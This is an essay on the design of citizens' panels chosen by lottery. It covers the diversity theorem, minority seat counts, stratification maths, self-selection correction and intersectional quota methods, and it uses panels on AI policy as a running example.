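The political theorist Hélène Landemore defends choosing representatives by lottery because it brings cognitive diversity, which she expects to improve a group's decisions. She draws on a 2004 theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, often summarised as "diversity trumps ability".

The theorem concerns a problem with a finite number of possible solutions. Each solution $x$ has a value $V(x)$, and one solution, $x^*$, is the best. A problem solver starts at some solution and improves it until they get stuck at $\phi(x)$. The main conditions are:

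- Solvers never make a solution worse, so $V(\phi(x)) \geq V(x)$, and they stay put once stuck.
- No solver reaches $x^*$ from every starting point.
- For every solution except $x^*$, at least one type of solver can improve it.
- One type of solver has the highest average performance.

In Hong and Page's model, members of a group take turns improving a solution, each starting where the last one stopped, until nobody can improve it further. Hong and Page proved that if the pool of solvers is large enough and the group is a suitable size, a randomly chosen group will outperform a group of the individually best solvers.

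Suppose there are four solutions with values 1, 2, 3 and 4. Type P solvers can get from 1 or 2 to 4 but get stuck at 3. Type Q solvers can only get from 3 to 4. If every starting point is equally likely, P averages 3.75 and Q averages 2.75. In a large pool with equal numbers of each type, the best ten individuals are all P, so as a group they get stuck if they start at 3. Ten people chosen at random will include both types 511 times out of 512, and a group with both types always reaches 4.

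In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson objected that Hong and Page's theorem is trivial. The "best" group loses because it consists of copies of one solver, and the third condition guarantees that a group with every type of solver never gets stuck. She also argued that randomness, rather than diversity, explained the success of the random groups in their computer simulations.

A defender can answer the first objection by saying that an easy proof may still identify conditions worth looking for in real groups. That's fair, but the theorem can't show that real groups meet those conditions. In 2019, the philosopher Daniel Singer answered the point about randomness by defending diversity as the explanation for the simulation results. In the same year, Patrick Grim and colleagues varied how randomly good solutions were scattered and found that the advantage of diverse groups depended on it.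 So whether diversity beats ability depends on the problem.

A panel that has to choose values faces a more basic difficulty, because the theorem assumes that everyone agrees on $V$. If P thinks the fourth solution is better than the third and Q thinks the reverse, each will keep undoing the other's work, and they have no shared scale for judging whether the group has improved. Landemore holds that political questions can have better and worse answers independently of what people vote for. Even if this is true of moral questions, panel members must be able to recognise a better answer when someone proposes it, and people with different values often can't agree on which answer is better.

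The theorem is more relevant when the members share a goal. For example, they might all want a chatbot to help nurses with questions about doses without helping someone plan an overdose. A nurse, a pharmacist and a teenager's parent may then each find a different flaw in a draft rule. But if the members disagree about how far to restrict adults' access to information for safety, the theorem gives no reason to expect a diverse panel to find the right balance.

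Organisers can't use the theorem to choose quotas, either. The relevant diversity is in how people solve problems, which questions about age or concern about AI don't measure. Landemore favours random selection partly because we can't know in advance which ways of thinking a problem will require. The theorem also doesn't support proportional seats as such, since a second Q adds nothing in the four-solution example.

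### Two seats or six?

Suppose 5% of the public thinks chatbots should refuse all medical questions. A proportional panel of 40 has two members with this view. An organiser who wants more diversity might include six.

The best argument for six is that they can take part in more of the discussion. If the panel splits into five tables of eight, six people can cover every table, while two can reach at most two tables at a time. Mansbridge gives spreading out like this as one reason why a single representative is often too few. She adds that several representatives can develop ideas together, find the confidence to defend an unpopular position, and show the range of views within their group. Here, some may distrust the chatbot's accuracy, while others may fear that people will stop seeing doctors.

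Mansbridge uses these reasons to defend proportional numbers for disadvantaged groups. She would give a group more than its proportional share when a useful perspective would otherwise have no seat. But the same reasons can also support more seats for a group that has only two.

A supporter of proportional seats can answer that members could change tables, or that an expert witness could present the minority's case to everyone. Dryzek and Niemeyer also argue against proportionality by citing an experiment in which a message's influence depended more on how often people heard it than on how many people said it. The result could equally be a warning that a larger group may have more influence, since six people have more opportunities than two to repeat a message.

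The best argument for giving the minority two seats rather than six is that the extra seats can change the result of a vote. Suppose a 40-member panel votes on a ban on medical advice. If the minority has two seats, both of its members support the ban, as do 17 of the other 38, so it fails by 19 votes to 21. If the minority has six seats, all six support the ban. If the other 34 members split in about the same proportion as before, 15 of them support it too, and it passes by 21 to 19 although nobody has changed their mind.

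Organisers could keep the six seats and weight the votes. Each of the six would count for one third of a vote and everyone else for about 1.12, and the ban would fail again. But weighting can't remove the six members' extra influence on the discussion, and telling people who have deliberated as equals that their votes count for less is awkward. If members change their minds, it also makes little sense to keep weighting their votes by their old opinions. A better option is for the diverse panel to write the proposals and for a separate, proportional sample to vote on them.

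Requiring a large majority reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Redman, who designs panels, says in *How representative is it really?* (Redman, Spada and Peixoto, 2023) that his panels need at least 80% support for a proposal. On a panel of 40, nine members could then block a proposal. To do so, the minority would need seven allies if it had two seats, but only three if it had six.

A panel can't give extra seats to every small minority. If ten views each had 5% support, giving each six seats would require a panel of 60. Organisers can favour only a few, so they have to decide which views deserve extra seats. Mansbridge says a deliberative body should select to some degree against views that are useless or harmful, but people will disagree about which those are. For example, one organiser might see the belief that today's chatbots are conscious as a neglected moral insight, while another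 might see it as a misunderstanding that would waste the panel's time.

Generous quotas for a minority view also make it easier for a pressure group to capture a panel, especially if applicants can guess which answer will improve their chances. A purely random draw makes such capture difficult. Spada and Peixoto, in DemocracySpot's *New publication*, describe an example from an online town hall where the public voted on questions for President Obama. Seven of the ten most popular questions about the budget concerned legalising marijuana, apparently because of a campaign by a pressure group.

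So extra seats are easier to defend when the panel's job is to find arguments than when the organisers will present its vote as the public's verdict.

### Matching the panel to its purpose

Panels on other subjects have had different purposes. In 2007 the organisers of a deliberative poll in Vermont invited 750 residents to discuss the state's electricity supply, and 152 agreed to take part. The organisers wanted to estimate what Vermonters would think if they knew more about the subject and had discussed it. A panel used for this kind of estimate should match the public as closely as possible, including on any attitudes that affect the answer.

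A Canadian project held eleven focus groups to discover people's hopes and concerns about genomics. It recruited people with no interest in the subject, people who were interested but not professionally involved, and people with a direct stake, such as researchers and regulators. Their shares of the population didn't matter much, because a concern was worth recording even if only one person raised it. A similar exercise on AI could give extra places to people an algorithm had wrongly accused of fraud.

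Many panels have to do both jobs, because they look for new ideas and then agree on recommendations. In Guelph, Ontario, delegates from neighbourhood groups proposed local projects and decided together which to fund. More variety can improve the proposals, but the final choice also has to be fair to everyone who lives with it. A sensible compromise is to start with a proportional panel and add a few seats for people with especially relevant experience.

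Fairness can also justify extra seats for some groups, such as poorer residents, who may depend more on public services and have less influence over politics elsewhere. Even an organiser who wants exact proportions has to decide which population to match. If a list of registered voters leaves out many Black citizens because of voter suppression, even a perfect sample of the list will underrepresent them. A panel on AI values recruited from online volunteers will similarly underrepresent people who are rarely online.

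Spada and Peixoto conclude that the make-up of a panel is a political decision and needs a political justification. They think statistics can't justify panels of 70 people or fewer, however carefully organisers stratify them. Redman defends such panels as "broadly representative", but agrees that strong claims are hard to support. These arguments can't settle what citizens themselves regard as fair representation. In practice, a panel with extra seats for people harmed by automated decisions may be an excellent way for an AI developer to find faults in a draft policy. But if 60% of that panel supports the policy, the developer shouldn't report the result as though 60% of the public would.

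## What balancing one characteristic does for the others

Organisers who balance a panel on age, gender and education usually hope that its opinions will be roughly balanced too. They are using demographics as a proxy, a measured variable that stands in for an unmeasured one. A proxy can fail because it predicts the opinion too weakly, or because the volunteers in each group think differently from the rest of the group. The mathematics is the same for AI as for any other subject, but nearly all the data below are about other subjects.

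### How much a proxy reduces chance imbalance

Suppose for now that everyone who gets an invitation takes part. A share $p$ of the public holds some view, for example that AI development should slow down. If organisers draw $k$ people completely at random, the panel's share will vary around $p$ from one draw to the next. The variance, which is the average squared distance from $p$, is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{k}.$$

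Now divide the public into strata. Stratum $h$ makes up a share $W_h$ of the public and gets the same share of the seats, and a share $p_h$ of its members hold the view. Each stratum is a small random draw of its own, so the variance of the panel's share becomes

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_h W_h\,p_h(1-p_h)=\frac{p(1-p)-\sum_h W_h(p_h-p)^2}{k}.$$

The two sides are equal because the $p_h$ average to $p$. The subtracted term is the entire reduction in variance from stratification. It is zero if the view is equally common in every stratum, and it removes all the variance if every stratum is unanimous.

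In an invented example, 60% of women and 40% of men want AI to slow down, and a panel of 40 must have 20 women and 20 men. Half the public holds the view, so a plain draw without the quota has a variance of $0.25/40$. The standard deviation, a rough guide to a panel's typical error, is the square root of this, or 7.9 percentage points. With the gender quota, the variance is $(0.25-0.01)/40$ and the standard deviation is 7.7 points. Although a 20-point gender gap is large by polling standards, the quota reduces the typical error by less than a tenth of a seat.

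The gain is small because the formula squares the gaps. Each gender is 10 points from the average, and $0.1^2$ is only 4% of 0.25. The table shows how strong a proxy has to be before it makes much difference.

| Share holding the view in two equal strata | Standard deviation, 40 seats | Seats a plain draw would need to do as well |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 7.9 points | 40 |
| 60% and 40% | 7.7 points | 42 |
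| 70% and 30% | 7.2 points | 48 |
| 80% and 20% | 6.3 points | 63 |
| 90% and 10% | 4.7 points | 111 |

Using several proxies at once helps, but each one adds little. Five unrelated variables, each as informative as gender in this example, would together remove about 20% of the variance if their effects added up. The standard deviation would still be 7.1 points.

The formula assumes exact seat numbers and a random draw within each stratum. Real panels use marginal quotas with some slack, so the formula is an approximate guide to what a proxy can do and probably overstates it slightly.

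### Groups that nobody listed

Organisers can't ask about every relevant opinion on the form, partly because members form some opinions only when they deliberate. In *No Stratification Without Representation*, Benadè, Gölz and Procaccia (2019) asked how stratification affects a group that the organisers never thought of. They point out that chance imbalance matters more for opinions than for demographics. If one panel has too few women, the next may have too many, and this evens out over many panels. But a panel with too few holders of a relevant opinion may make a bad decision on its one subject, and a later panel on a different subject won't make up for it.

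Their main result is that stratification does almost no harm. Let $n$ be the size of the population. If every stratum is large enough to deserve at least one seat, then for any unlisted group, the variance under stratification is at most

$$\frac{n-1}{n-k}$$

times the variance under a plain draw. For the Irish Citizens' Assembly, which had 99 ordinary members, this factor is about 1.00003.

The proof needs a careful rounding method, because a stratum's proportional share of seats is rarely a whole number. The method lines up the population stratum by stratum and cuts the line into $k$ equal blocks, one for each seat. If a block lies inside one stratum, that stratum gets the seat. If it spans two, a lottery weighted by their shares of the block decides between them. This method gives everyone the same chance of serving. In the Irish case, women's proportional share was 50.66 seats, so they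 would get 51 with a probability of about 66% and 50 otherwise.

A second result limits the benefits of stratification. Among methods that give everyone an equal chance of selection, none can reduce the variance for one group without increasing it for another. A panel of 40 always contains 780 pairs of people, so a method that makes some pairs less likely to serve together must make other pairs more likely to do so. The proof also implies that the variance averaged over all possible groups of a given size is the same for every such method. Stratification therefore helps only if it reduces the variance for the groups that matter, which requires choosing variables that predict the relevant opinions.

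Benadè and colleagues simulated stratified panels of 50 using the General Social Survey, a large American survey. They built the strata by combining 14 characteristics, including age, race, education, religion and party, in a random order. Most of the designs were about as accurate on other survey answers as an unstratified random draw of 51 people.

Then one of the researchers designed strata by hand. He could see the 14 characteristics and five political attitudes for each year of the survey, but the team tested his designs on five other attitudes he hadn't seen. His designs did better than the random ones, and in four cases the gain was equivalent to more than four extra seats. That saving matters because the Irish assembly cost roughly €10,000 per member. But the benefit varied by attitude. Ignoring losses from rounding, his design for 2016 would have removed 14.9% of the variance in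 support for reducing income inequality, but only 3.7% of the variance in support for spending on parks. These reductions would lower the standard deviation by about 8% and 2%.

The team also told him one of the hidden questions for each year and let him revise his strata. One revision gained about a seat, but the other, for a question about tax, made the panel slightly less accurate. So even a specialist who knew the question couldn't reliably guess which characteristics would predict the answers.

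### A test on climate concern

Kalayci and colleagues ran the most direct test of proxies in panel selection. They treated 1,151 British survey respondents as a pool and repeatedly drew panels of 40 from it to see whether quotas on demographics or party would also balance the panels on concern about climate change.

They measured the imbalance by total variation distance. If $s_\ell$ is the panel's share at concern level $\ell$ and $r_\ell$ is the pool's share, the distance is

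$$\mathrm{TV}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_\ell |s_\ell-r_\ell|.$$

In the pool, 37.8% were very concerned, 43.5% fairly concerned, 14.9% not very concerned and 3.7% not at all concerned. A panel of 40 with 20, 15, 4 and 1 members at these levels would differ from the pool by 12.2, 6.0, 4.9 and 1.2 percentage points. Half the sum of these differences is about 12 points, or 0.12. Multiplying this by 40 gives the number of members organisers would have to swap to match the pool, which is about five.

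The researchers drew 250 panels under each of four sets of rules. The first was a plain random draw. The second used LEXIMIN with quotas on seven demographic variables, the third added party, and the fourth also added climate concern itself. All quotas allowed a tolerance of one seat either way.

| Quotas | Mean error | Mean error in seats | Error exceeded by 5% of panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0939 | 3.8 | 0.172 |
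| Seven demographics | 0.0945 | 3.8 | 0.185 |
| Demographics and party | 0.0910 | 3.6 | 0.165 |
| Demographics, party and climate concern | 0.0353 | 1.4 | 0.060 |

The first three results are practically the same. Judging by the spread of the panels, each mean has a sampling error of roughly 0.003, so we can't conclude that demographic quotas increased the error or that party quotas reduced it. The quota on concern clearly helped, reducing the mean error by 62% compared with a plain draw.

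The variance formula predicts this result, even though party and climate concern were related. Their Cramér's V, which measures association from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), was 0.261. In this case, its square, 0.068, is a weighted average of the share of variance that exact party strata would remove at each level of concern. Removing 7% of the variance reduces the standard deviation by about 3.5%. From the pool's figures, the formula predicts a mean error of about 0.095 with no quotas and 0.091 with exact party strata, very close to what the simulation found.

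The figures for individual parties show why the effect is so small. In the pool, 69% of Green supporters were very concerned about climate change, compared with 15% of Reform UK supporters, but together these two parties had only 28% of the respondents. Among Labour supporters, the largest group, 45% were very concerned, close to the average of 38%. Even for this level of concern, where party is most informative, exact party strata would remove only 11% of the variance.

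Kalayci and colleagues repeated the test with panels of 20, 60 and 80, with stricter and looser quotas, and with a different way of constructing panels. A quota on concern always did better than a plain draw, while demographic and party quotas sometimes did better and sometimes worse.

The method used to draw a panel can also affect its balance on characteristics that aren't on the list. LEXIMIN spreads its probability over relatively few panels, and if none of them is balanced on an unlisted characteristic, no draw will be. De Azevedo and Gölz took the quota lists of real assemblies, removed the quotas for one characteristic at a time, such as age, and checked whether the panels still met them. Their own method, which gives every valid panel the same probability, was more likely to succeed than LEXIMIN and similar programs, mainly because those programs had no chance of meeting the removed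 quotas for a fair fraction of the characteristics. Organisers who hope for balance on an unlisted characteristic should therefore prefer a method that spreads probability more evenly over the valid panels.

The climate test compares the panels with the pool, not with the British public, so it measures only the imbalance that chance adds in the final draw. If climate sceptics were less willing to join the pool, every panel could match the pool perfectly and still contain too few of them. The test also provides no direct evidence about opinions on AI, which demographics and party may predict better or worse than they predict opinions on climate.

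### Who volunteers within each group

Self-selection can skew a panel much more than chance can. In the earlier invented example, 60% of women and 40% of men want AI to slow down. If the figures among volunteers are 70% and 50%, and organisers seat 20 women and 20 men as the quota requires, then on average 14 of the women and 10 of the men will want AI to slow down. That is 60% of the panel, compared with 50% of the public.

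A modest difference in willingness would be enough to cause this. It would happen if about 4.6% of people with the view accepted the invitation, compared with 3% of everyone else. An organiser who sees only the volunteers' age and gender couldn't detect it.

In general, if a share $v_h$ of the volunteers in stratum $h$ hold the view, a panel with exact quotas and a random draw within each stratum will on average be off by

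$$\sum_h W_h(v_h-p_h).$$

The panel size $k$ doesn't appear in this formula, so a larger panel doesn't reduce the error from self-selection. Chance and self-selection together give a typical error of about 12.5 points with 40 members, and would still give about 10.3 with 400.

A gender quota corrects the part of the skew that comes from having the wrong number of women. If women made up 75% of the pool, a plain draw would give a panel in which 65% wanted AI to slow down. The quota would lower this to 60%, removing 5 of the 15 points of skew.

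But a quota can also make the hidden imbalance worse. Suppose instead that women make up only 25% of the pool. A plain draw would then produce a panel where 55% want AI to slow down, because the shortage of women partly offsets that group's enthusiasm for taking part. Correcting the gender balance removes this offset and raises the share to 60%. The quota may still be worthwhile for its own sake, but organisers shouldn't assume that fixing a visible imbalance always reduces the hidden ones.

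How often volunteers differ from other people in their own demographic group has to be measured and can't be derived mathematically. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth, 2025) describes pools as usually highly self-selected on ideology as well as demographics, which makes such differences likely.

The 2019 guarantee for unlisted groups doesn't cover this situation, because it assumes that everyone the lottery picks will serve. In *Paper*, a summary for the sortition blog Equality by Lot, Gölz writes that self-selection "invalidates the strong representation guarantees of sortition". He adds in the comments that once people no longer have equal chances, stratification alone won't restore representativeness for arbitrary groups. When a reader asked whether the women who volunteer might differ from those who don't, Gölz replied that the survey data didn't show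 who would have volunteered.

### Correcting for willingness to take part

One response is to estimate how willing each kind of person is to volunteer, and then favour the reluctant. Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition*, assume that person $i$ joins the pool with probability $q_i$ if invited. Their program then selects each volunteer with a probability proportional to $1/q_i$:

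$$\pi_i=k\,\frac{1/q_i}{\sum_{j\in\text{pool}}1/q_j}.$$

A volunteer from a group in which 2% accept is twice as likely to get a seat as one from a group in which 4% accept. This offsets the difference in acceptance rates, so everyone in the population has nearly the same chance of ending up on the panel. If the $q_i$ are right, every group, including those nobody listed, gets close to its proportional share on average, which quotas alone can't achieve.

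The $q_i$ are hard to estimate because organisers have no information about the people who ignored the letter. Flanigan and colleagues compared 1,715 volunteers for Climate Assembly UK, a national assembly held in 2020, with 1,915 respondents to the European Social Survey, who represented the general public. Their model multiplies a baseline probability of accepting by a factor of at most one for each of a person's characteristics. They estimated that highly educated, older, urban, male and non-white people were more likely to volunteer. About 2.9% of those invited volunteered, but the estimated probability for some volunteers was as low as 0.78%.

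This method gives everyone with the same recorded characteristics the same $q_i$. In the invented AI example, 4% of women and 3.6% of men volunteer. A program given only gender would use 4% for every woman, although the true figure is about 4.7% for women who want AI to slow down and 3% for those who don't. It would correct the number of women on the panel, but 70% of them would still want AI to slow down, and the panel would still be 10 points off. The error disappears only if, within each combination of recorded characteristics, volunteers are as likely as non-volunteers to want AI to slow down.

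The researchers checked their model by using it to predict the pool's makeup, and the predictions matched the real pool well, even on pairs of characteristics. But these checks use the same recorded characteristics as the model, so they can't detect a skew in anything else. The researchers acknowledge that the model may not capture why people take part, but they doubt that this would systematically disadvantage particular groups. The example shows how it could, since people who don't want AI to slow down lose seats in every draw.

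Climate Assembly UK provides a real case. Based on their share of the public, people who were "not at all concerned" about climate change deserved 6.5 of the 110 seats. Only four of the 1,715 volunteers gave that answer, so they were about 25 times scarcer in the pool than in the public. Demographic weights can't make up such a shortage. The invitations reached about 60,000 people, so even a volunteer with the lowest estimated willingness would have had a chance of roughly

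$$110\times\frac{1/0.0078}{60{,}000}\approx 0.24.$$

If all four had been in that position, they could have expected about one seat between them.

Flanigan and colleagues left climate concern out of their main analysis for this reason, but also ran a version that included it. In that version, 754 of 1,000 simulated pools had too few unconcerned volunteers to meet a lower quota of six seats. The correction could give everyone a nearly equal chance when the simulated invitations reached 600,000 people, ten times the actual number. Asking about the attitude can therefore solve the problem only if enough people with the rarer answer volunteer. Even then, the unconcerned people who volunteer for a climate assembly may differ from those who don't.

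Researchers have begun to use the same tools for AI. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) uses LEXIMIN to draw a panel of 145 from people who had rated AI replies, with US quotas on seven attributes. The panel met every quota, and no constrained category was more than 4.4 points from its target. But the panel would pass these checks just as easily if people who sign up to rate chatbots liked chatbots more than others of the same age, gender and education did.

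## Combined categories and the limits of small panels

Balancing a panel on gender and education separately doesn't balance it on combinations of the two. This matters when people with a particular combination of traits know or want something that others don't. For example, an older immigrant whose hearing and accent both make a voice assistant hard to use may notice faults that other older people and other immigrants miss. Organisers who try to reserve places for such combinations soon run out of seats. The arithmetic is the same for any subject, but the selection methods and pilots below come from work on citizens' assemblies in general, not panels on AI.

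### Counting the cells

Suppose an organiser records gender in two categories, age in five, education in three, ethnicity in five, party in five and view of AI in three. The number of cells is

$$2\times5\times3\times5\times5\times3=2{,}250.$$

The six variables combine into 2,250 cells, so a panel of 40 leaves at least 2,210 of them empty. Marginal quotas are much easier to meet because there are only 23, one for each value of each variable. A seventh variable with four values would add four quotas but raise the number of cells to 9,000.

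A panel of 40 that matches the public's proportions can't cover even every pair of characteristics. The six variables produce 216 pairs of values, such as "woman and graduate", and each member counts towards 15 of them. In principle, 25 carefully chosen people could cover all 216 if they didn't have to match those proportions. But an ethnic group with 5% of the population is due two seats out of 40, and two people can't cover five age bands.

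The alternative is to leave combinations to chance. If a group makes up a share $s$ of the public and everyone accepts the invitation, the probability that a random panel of $k$ people includes nobody from that group is $(1-s)^k$.

| Group's share of the public | Absent from a panel of 40 | Absent from a panel of 100 | Seats needed for a 95% chance of at least one member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 67% | 37% | 299 |
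| 2% | 45% | 13% | 149 |
| 5% | 13% | 0.6% | 59 |
| 10% | 1.5% | under 0.1% | 29 |

A 2% group is large compared with most cells. The average cell in the example contains 0.04% of the public, and a random panel of 40 would include no one from it about 98% of the time.

### A panel that meets its quotas and is still lopsided

Suppose half the public are women, half are graduates, and women and men are equally likely to have a degree. A proportional panel of 40 would have ten people in each combination of gender and education. The panel below also has 20 women and 20 graduates, so it meets both marginal quotas exactly.

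| | Graduates | Non-graduates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Men | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 20 | 20 | 40 |

Every woman on this panel is a graduate and no man is. If the women argue for stricter limits on chatbots, nobody can tell whether gender or education explains their view. The panel also has no women without degrees to speak from their own experience.

In general, if a panel of $k$ has $w$ women and $g$ graduates, the number of graduate women, $x$, can be anything in the range

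$$\max(0,\,w+g-k)\leq x\leq\min(w,\,g).$$

Here the range is 0 to 20, so the two quotas don't restrict the combination. If the panel instead had 36 women and 36 graduates, at least 32 members would have to be female graduates. Marginal quotas therefore best protect combinations of large majorities, which need the least protection.

### How large would a panel have to be?

Spada and Peixoto argue in *Reflections on the representativeness of citizens’ assemblies and similar innovations* that stratification can't make up for a small panel, because there are too many combinations of categories to cover. They imagine a population split into five equal groups each by ethnicity, age, income and location, and two by gender. A sample with one person from every combination needs $5^4\times2=1{,}250$ people. If one ethnic group has only a tenth of the population, a proportional sample has to be twice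 as large, 2,500, to include one of its members in every combination. To estimate opinion within each combination, they multiply 2,500 by about 370, the sample size for a margin of error of five percentage points, and get 925,000.

The figure of 1,250 is a minimum, because a purely random sample of that size would miss about 37% of the combinations. Organisers can manage with fewer than 925,000 people by recruiting extra people from small groups. With only two ethnic groups, there would be 500 combinations, and 370 people from each would come to 185,000, which is still far larger than any panel.

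Spada and Peixoto accept that a panel, unlike a survey, deliberates towards one set of recommendations and isn't meant to estimate what each subgroup thinks. They see this difference as a further reason for organisers not to claim a survey's kind of representativeness.

The reply is a sufficient answer to the 925,000 figure, since nobody needs a precise estimate for every cell. But a panel would still need 1,250 people just to include someone from each combination. A defender of small panels therefore has to give up on including every combination too, and claim only that the larger groups are present in roughly the right numbers. That defence is reasonable as long as the organisers don't report what "young women on the panel" thought as a finding about young women.

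Larger panels would help. The political scientist Robert Dahl, who proposed such bodies over three decades ago, suggested 1,000 members. But Spada and Peixoto point out that a panel of nearly 1,000 would need hundreds of moderators. If 100 small groups each proposed one idea, every group would have to consider 100 ideas.

### Quotas on a few combinations

Organisers can set quotas for the combinations they care about most. In the lopsided example, a quota of 9 to 11 graduate women would also keep each of the other three combinations between 9 and 11, because the totals for women and graduates are fixed.

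A joint quota guarantees seats only for the combinations it names. Ebadian and Micha (2024), in *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation*, give the example of a panel with joint quotas on gender and race and a separate quota on income. Such a panel can have the right number of Black women and the right number of people with high incomes, but no Black women with high incomes.

Setting a quota for a combined category also requires knowing that category's share of the population. A census can supply this for women with degrees, but de Azevedo and Gölz note that it is often unknown for more complex groups. An organiser would struggle, for example, to find a reliable figure for how many Asian women over 55 are excited about AI.

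With so few seats, organisers need a reason to choose one combination over another. Spada and Peixoto suggest starting from a known failure of inclusion. If a city's planning meetings keep attracting developers and business owners but not renters, organisers can reserve places for renters and offer them incentives to come. Similarly, an AI developer that had consulted only office workers could reserve places for women in low-paid jobs where an algorithm sets their shifts.

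### Choosing people who are close to the public

Ebadian and Micha measure how far apart any two people are instead of listing groups, and require that no sufficiently large set of similar people is too far from the panel. For a characteristic such as ethnicity, the distance is 0 if two people have the same value and 1 if they don't. For a number such as income, it is the difference between their values divided by the largest difference in the population. The overall distance is a weighted sum of these.

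A person's cost under panel $P$, written $c_q(i,P)$, is their distance from the $q$-th closest member. With $q=1$, a woman cares only about the member most like her, and with $q=3$ she wants three members who are fairly like her. If the population has $n$ people and the panel has $k$ seats, every $n/k$ people are entitled to choose one seat. Ebadian and Micha call a panel proportionally representative if, for every alternative panel $P'$,

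$$\bigl|\{i: c_q(i,P)>c_q(i,P')\}\bigr|<|P'|\,\frac{n}{k}.$$

The left side is the number of people who are closer to $P'$ than to $P$. On a panel of 40, each seat corresponds to 2.5% of the public, so the panel fails the test if, for example, 5% of the public would all be better represented by two other people. Economists say that a panel that passes this test is in the "core".

Such a panel doesn't always exist, so Ebadian and Micha count only people whose distance would shrink by more than some factor $\alpha$. Their selection method works as follows:

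1. Everyone in the population starts with a share $k/n$ of a seat.
2. A circle grows around each person at the same speed.
3. When the people inside a circle have unused shares that add up to one seat, the program sets aside a seat for them and uses up those shares.
4. This continues until the program has set aside all $k$ seats.
5. A lottery picks a different person for each seat, in such a way that everyone's total chance of selection is exactly $k/n$.

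Every panel this method can produce passes the test with $\alpha=6$ for every value of $q$. No method that gives everyone an equal chance can guarantee a factor below 2.

A factor of six is a weak guarantee when distances are short. Suppose the distance between two people is the number of characteristics, out of six, on which they differ. If 2.5% of the public could share a representative who differs from each of them on one characteristic, the guarantee would still allow a panel whose members differ from everyone in that group on all six. For $q=1$, Ebadian and Micha prove a better factor of about 3.57, which means at least one person in the group must have a panel member who differs from them on at most three characteristics. The 2% group from earlier gets no guarantee of its own because it is smaller than 2.5% of the public.

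The method did much better in tests than in the worst case. Ebadian and Micha drew panels of 40 using American census data with five characteristics. About 8.3% of the population shared a single combination of these, and the method always gave that group at least the three seats it was entitled to, while a plain random draw often gave it fewer. They also tested British survey data with about 250 characteristics, where no combination covered more than 0.2% of the population and the random draw had no such extreme failures. So the method is most useful when many people are alike on the chosen characteristics, and a longer list leaves fewer groups large enough to be entitled to a seat.

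Ebadian and Micha also warn that an all-male panel could pass their test even if half the population were women, since a woman may be close to a man who resembles her in other ways. They suggest treating each circle as an extra characteristic, with a quota of at least one member, alongside the ordinary quotas. An organiser could then use LEXIMIN to draw the panel from a pool of volunteers, if the pool is varied enough to meet both sets of quotas. The result still depends on the weights used to measure distance, and giving view of AI twice the weight of ethnicity, for example, is the same kind of choice as writing a list of quotas.

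### Giving every valid panel the same chance

De Azevedo and Gölz's method gives every panel that meets the quotas the same probability, which makes odd combinations less likely without anyone having to specify them. In the gender and education example, suppose the pool has 100 volunteers in each of the four combinations. If every panel with 20 women and 20 graduates is equally likely, about 98% of draws will have between 7 and 13 graduate women, and the chance of drawing the lopsided panel is less than one in a billion.

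But the method reproduces whatever combinations are in the pool. If the pool has 160 graduate women, 40 women without degrees, 40 graduate men and 160 men without degrees, a typical panel will have about 16 graduate women and only four women without degrees, even though it meets both marginal quotas exactly.

De Azevedo and Gölz compared selection programs on 39 real lotteries by counting how many different combinations of all the listed characteristics appeared on a panel. On their normalised scale, the equal-probability draw scored 0.914 and LEXIMIN 0.823. The older LEGACY program scored 0.908, so most of the equal-probability draw's gain over LEXIMIN seems to come from avoiding LEXIMIN's reliance on relatively few panels. The researchers call this intersectional diversity rather than representation, because the panels are more varied but no particular combination is guaranteed a seat.

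The extra variety comes with a lower chance of selection for the least likely volunteer. Across 47 lotteries, that chance averaged 3.4% under the equal-probability draw and 8.0% under LEXIMIN. A second version of the method is designed to match LEXIMIN's selection chances while spreading probability as evenly as possible over the valid panels. It scored 0.910 for variety, so organisers can have most of both advantages. However, it takes much more computation, and the researchers could run it on only 48 of their 86 cases. The basic method is also less reliable with many variables, and the eight cases in which it failed to produce a panel all had at least eight.

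### Taking turns

A group too small for a seat on one panel may deserve a seat over several panels. *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies* gives an example with four seats per panel and four groups, which make up a half, a quarter, an eighth and an eighth of the population. The first group gets two seats and the second gets one. The two smallest groups take turns with the last seat, so both have had a member after two panels.

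The method uses distances in the same way as Ebadian and Micha's, and counts seats cumulatively. After two panels of 40, a group needs only 1.25% of the public to qualify for a representative, so the 2% group would be due one. An average cell in the six-variable example would have to wait for 57 panels. Permanent assemblies usually renew their membership every six or twelve months, so that would take 28 to 57 years.

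These guarantees are also approximate. If organisers want proportional representation on each panel and also across the first two panels combined, the first three combined and so on, the error factor in the proof grows exponentially with the number of panels. If they require it only for the combined panels, the factor stays constant, but an individual panel may be unbalanced.

Rotation works best when successive panels deal with the same questions. If the first panel writes rules on medical advice and the second writes rules on children's use of chatbots, a group that gets its first seat on the second panel had no say in the rules on medical advice.

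### What EU-CIEMBLY asks for

Intersectionality is the idea that disadvantages such as racism and poverty interact, so people who face several of them meet barriers that can't be seen by looking at any one category. EU-CIEMBLY, an EU-funded research project, aims to have citizens' assemblies take account of this. CORDIS's *Unlocking true inclusion in citizens’ assemblies* (2026), a summary from the EU's research news service, describes the project's September 2026 policy brief. It names race, gender, class, disability and migration status as overlapping sources of disadvantage, and calls for real inclusion of people who belong to several marginalised groups.

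No panel of ordinary size could do this by filling every cell. Even if each of the five characteristics had only two values, there would be 32 cells, and with five ethnic groups and three classes there would be 120. The project's housing pilots were small. *Housing in Europe*, from the project's technology partner Make.org, reports 50 participants in Colchester, England, and 60 in Cyprus. Suppose 10% of a country's people belong to an ethnic minority, 20% are disabled and half are women. If these characteristics are unrelated, disabled women from the minority make up 1% of the population, and a random panel of 60 would include none of them 55% of the time.

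The recommendations that CORDIS describes are for organisers to treat intersectionality as a continuous practice rather than a one-off recruitment requirement, and they don't require a seat for every combination of categories. They include childcare, transport and digital training, regular checks that members can take part fully, and EU-wide standards for inclusion. These measures cost money but don't take up seats on the panel. They may also make disadvantaged people more willing to volunteer, which quotas can't do.

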